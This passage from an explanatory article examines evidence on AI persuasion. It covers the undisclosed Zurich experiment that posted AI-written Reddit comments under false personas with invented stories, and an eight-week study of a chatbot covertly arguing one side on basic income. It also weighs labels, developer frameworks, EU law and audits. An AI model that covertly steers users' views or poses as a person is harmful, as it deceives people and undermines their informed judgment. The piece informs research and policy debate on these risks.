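The university initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologized and permanently stopped using the data. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and Retraction Watch learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The success rates therefore come from a short summary of an abandoned study.

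The summary also reports that no forum member ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit may still have detected some of the accounts. It removed 21 of the 34, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, although the article adds that the order of events is unclear.

### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

A company that runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need fake accounts, because people already use its chatbot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. This was easy to notice, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a subtler version would work on people who had agreed to take part.

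Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a model openly argued against their view.

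| Effect on views of a basic income | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden persuasion had little effect, partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. Covert persuasion on other issues would have been even harder, since only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

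The rarity of the hidden arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Among people who received at least one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change by a larger amount. The hidden messages were also short. The sentences that named a basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

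The tenfold gap between the two methods probably exaggerates the difference in their lasting influence. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but often weeks after a hidden argument. When Velez and colleagues looked only at people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before answering, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's 0.36. People entered that group through their own behavior, so the figure is only suggestive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that only about a seventh of a model's effect remained after most of a year. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would shrink to about 0.05.

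People in the hidden persuasion group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't clearly use it less during the experiment, though they were being paid to use it. Velez and colleagues note that a company might produce a larger effect by training a model to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions. The effect would probably be smaller on a more heated issue.

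### Influence operations and campaigns

Governments, propagandists and campaigns are already using models for persuasion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind the misuse include suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so the report doesn't show how common such operations are. The company also can't observe people who use other companies' models.

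Campaigns use models more openly. In the 2026 US midterm campaign, bots trained to sound like a candidate held personalized text conversations with voters (Javaid, 2026, *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*).

There is much less evidence that these covert efforts changed minds. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports from 2024 of covert operations that used models to write comments and create fake personas but attracted little audience. Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now.

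That argument works better for campaigns than for covert operations. A campaign that had found a way to win over many voters would probably boast about it, and its rivals would copy it. A successful covert operation would try to avoid detection, and those that companies expose may be the clumsier ones. Still, an operation large enough to shift national opinion would need many accounts or readers, which would make it harder to hide.

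### Whether reach matters more than skill

A message has to reach people before it can convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included both steps when they compared the cost of persuading voters through chatbots with the cost of doing so through ordinary campaigning. The contests against debaters and canvassers measured only how well the messages convinced people, because the researchers had paid them to take part.

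The results from Velez and colleagues illustrate the difference. Suppose a chatbot with ten million users shifts support for a policy by one percentage point, or 100,000 people. To match that, a campaign using open conversations that shift support by an average of 21 points would need to hold them with about 476,000 people. If only 1.7% of voters reply to its texts, as in the campaign that Tadepalli describes, it would have to text about 28 million people, even if everyone who replies finishes the conversation. The chatbot's true effect could easily be zero, but the example shows how a large audience can make up for weak persuasion.

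Hackenburg and colleagues argue that online messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. One post may reach a thousand times as many people as another, but even a very good argument is unlikely to be a thousand times as convincing as an average one.

The main reply is that models can hold long conversations with little human labor. People would need about 111,000 hours to hold 476,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. Few campaigns could find that much skilled labor, but a model could hold thousands of conversations at once. It also becomes worthwhile to repeatedly approach people who are unlikely to respond.

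Language models make conversation cheaper, but campaigns usually still have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that models save a campaign only a quarter to a half of its costs once the cost of reaching people is included. Cheap conversation therefore matters most where reaching people is free, such as on a forum where people ask to be challenged or in a popular chatbot.

However, chatbot users rarely bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in late September 2026, shortly before the midterms. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

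The companies that have these audiences may therefore gain more influence than the campaigns that pay to use their models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every side in a debate had access to the same models, the developers could decide which positions the models would argue for.

### Labels on AI-written text

Experiments give little reason to think that labeling text as AI-written, a seemingly obvious safeguard, makes it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labeled messages were as persuasive as unlabeled ones.

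An AI label may even make people more open to persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones, so they apparently saw little point in trying to change its mind.

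People may defend their views on abortion more firmly than their views on exercise, whoever is arguing with them. In the earlier test on conspiracy theories, introducing the model as a human expert instead of an AI made no significant difference. These results suggest that an AI label doesn't weaken an argument much, but they don't show that it usually strengthens one.

Information about a model's purpose may protect people better than a plain "written by AI" label. Velez and colleagues cite one study in which models became less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased, and another in which a short lesson about AI helped people resist political persuasion.

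Labels can still help keep bots out. The Zurich team's comments would have broken r/ChangeMyView's rules even with a label, but moderators could have removed them immediately. Readers could also have ignored them, or at least known that the stories of abuse were invented. Experiments that assign people to read a labeled message can't measure these benefits.

### What developers restrict

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. Most limits target manipulation, so they are hard to apply to persuasion that is truthful but one-sided.

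Two leading developers moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks from its models, originally tracked persuasion along with dangers such as cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. It now reserves those categories for severe, measurable harms that would be sudden or irreversible, and handles political manipulation through its rules for models and customers and by investigating misuse.

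Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, building on its research into how models manipulate people. The framework sets a warning threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and cause severe, large-scale harm.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some support to OpenAI's view, because hidden persuasion had a small effect that grew no clearer over eight weeks. But the experiment tested only one restrained instruction. A company that no longer tracks an ability may also be slower to notice if it suddenly improves. DeepMind's approach is better suited to catching this, but it would do little about an operation like the one on Reddit, which used ordinary models and caused harm well below DeepMind's threshold.

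Usage rules are better suited to that kind of operation. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's rules restrict disinformation and fake online engagement and require customers to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. The Reddit accounts did not disclose this. But a company can enforce its rules only on its own services, and the Zurich team also used Llama 3.1, which anyone can run on their own hardware.

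### What European law restricts

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

A chatbot that used lies to talk someone out of cancer treatment could meet all of these conditions. The Reddit accounts were deceptive, but it would be hard to show that changing someone's opinion on a topic like teachers' pay caused significant harm. A campaign bot that selects true facts favoring its candidate probably wouldn't meet the conditions, because one-sided advocacy isn't normally considered deceptive. Selective facts can still mislead people, though less effectively than lies. When researchers told GPT-4o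 to use only accurate claims, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

The Act's disclosure duties don't depend on harm. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it. The Act set both duties to start in August 2026, well after the Reddit experiment.

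These duties are aimed at undisclosed bots, but the rule on published text exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The Zurich researchers did review every comment, but they posted under false identities, so they could hardly claim to be taking public responsibility. A chatbot that identifies itself as AI would satisfy the disclosure duty no matter how slanted its arguments were.

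The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more kinds of persuasion. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes that risk as including the use of persuasion, personalized targeting or deception to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. Truthful but one-sided persuasion could therefore count if it were strategic and large enough. But the obligation falls on the developer, so the code wouldn't directly restrain a campaign or propaganda office that uses the model.

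### Checking what chatbots tell people

Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly audit chatbots by sending them the same questions and checking whether the answers change. If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to favor a policy, the bias would have to appear in some of its replies. An audit could reveal a slant even if every statement was true, for example if the chatbot began mentioning the benefits of a basic income much more often than its costs.

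Audits would be less effective if a chatbot adapted its arguments to each user, because auditors might never see the version a particular voter sees. Audits also require a chatbot that outsiders can question. There was no public chatbot behind the Reddit accounts, so finding them depended on the platform, which can look for suspicious patterns across accounts that no single reader would notice.
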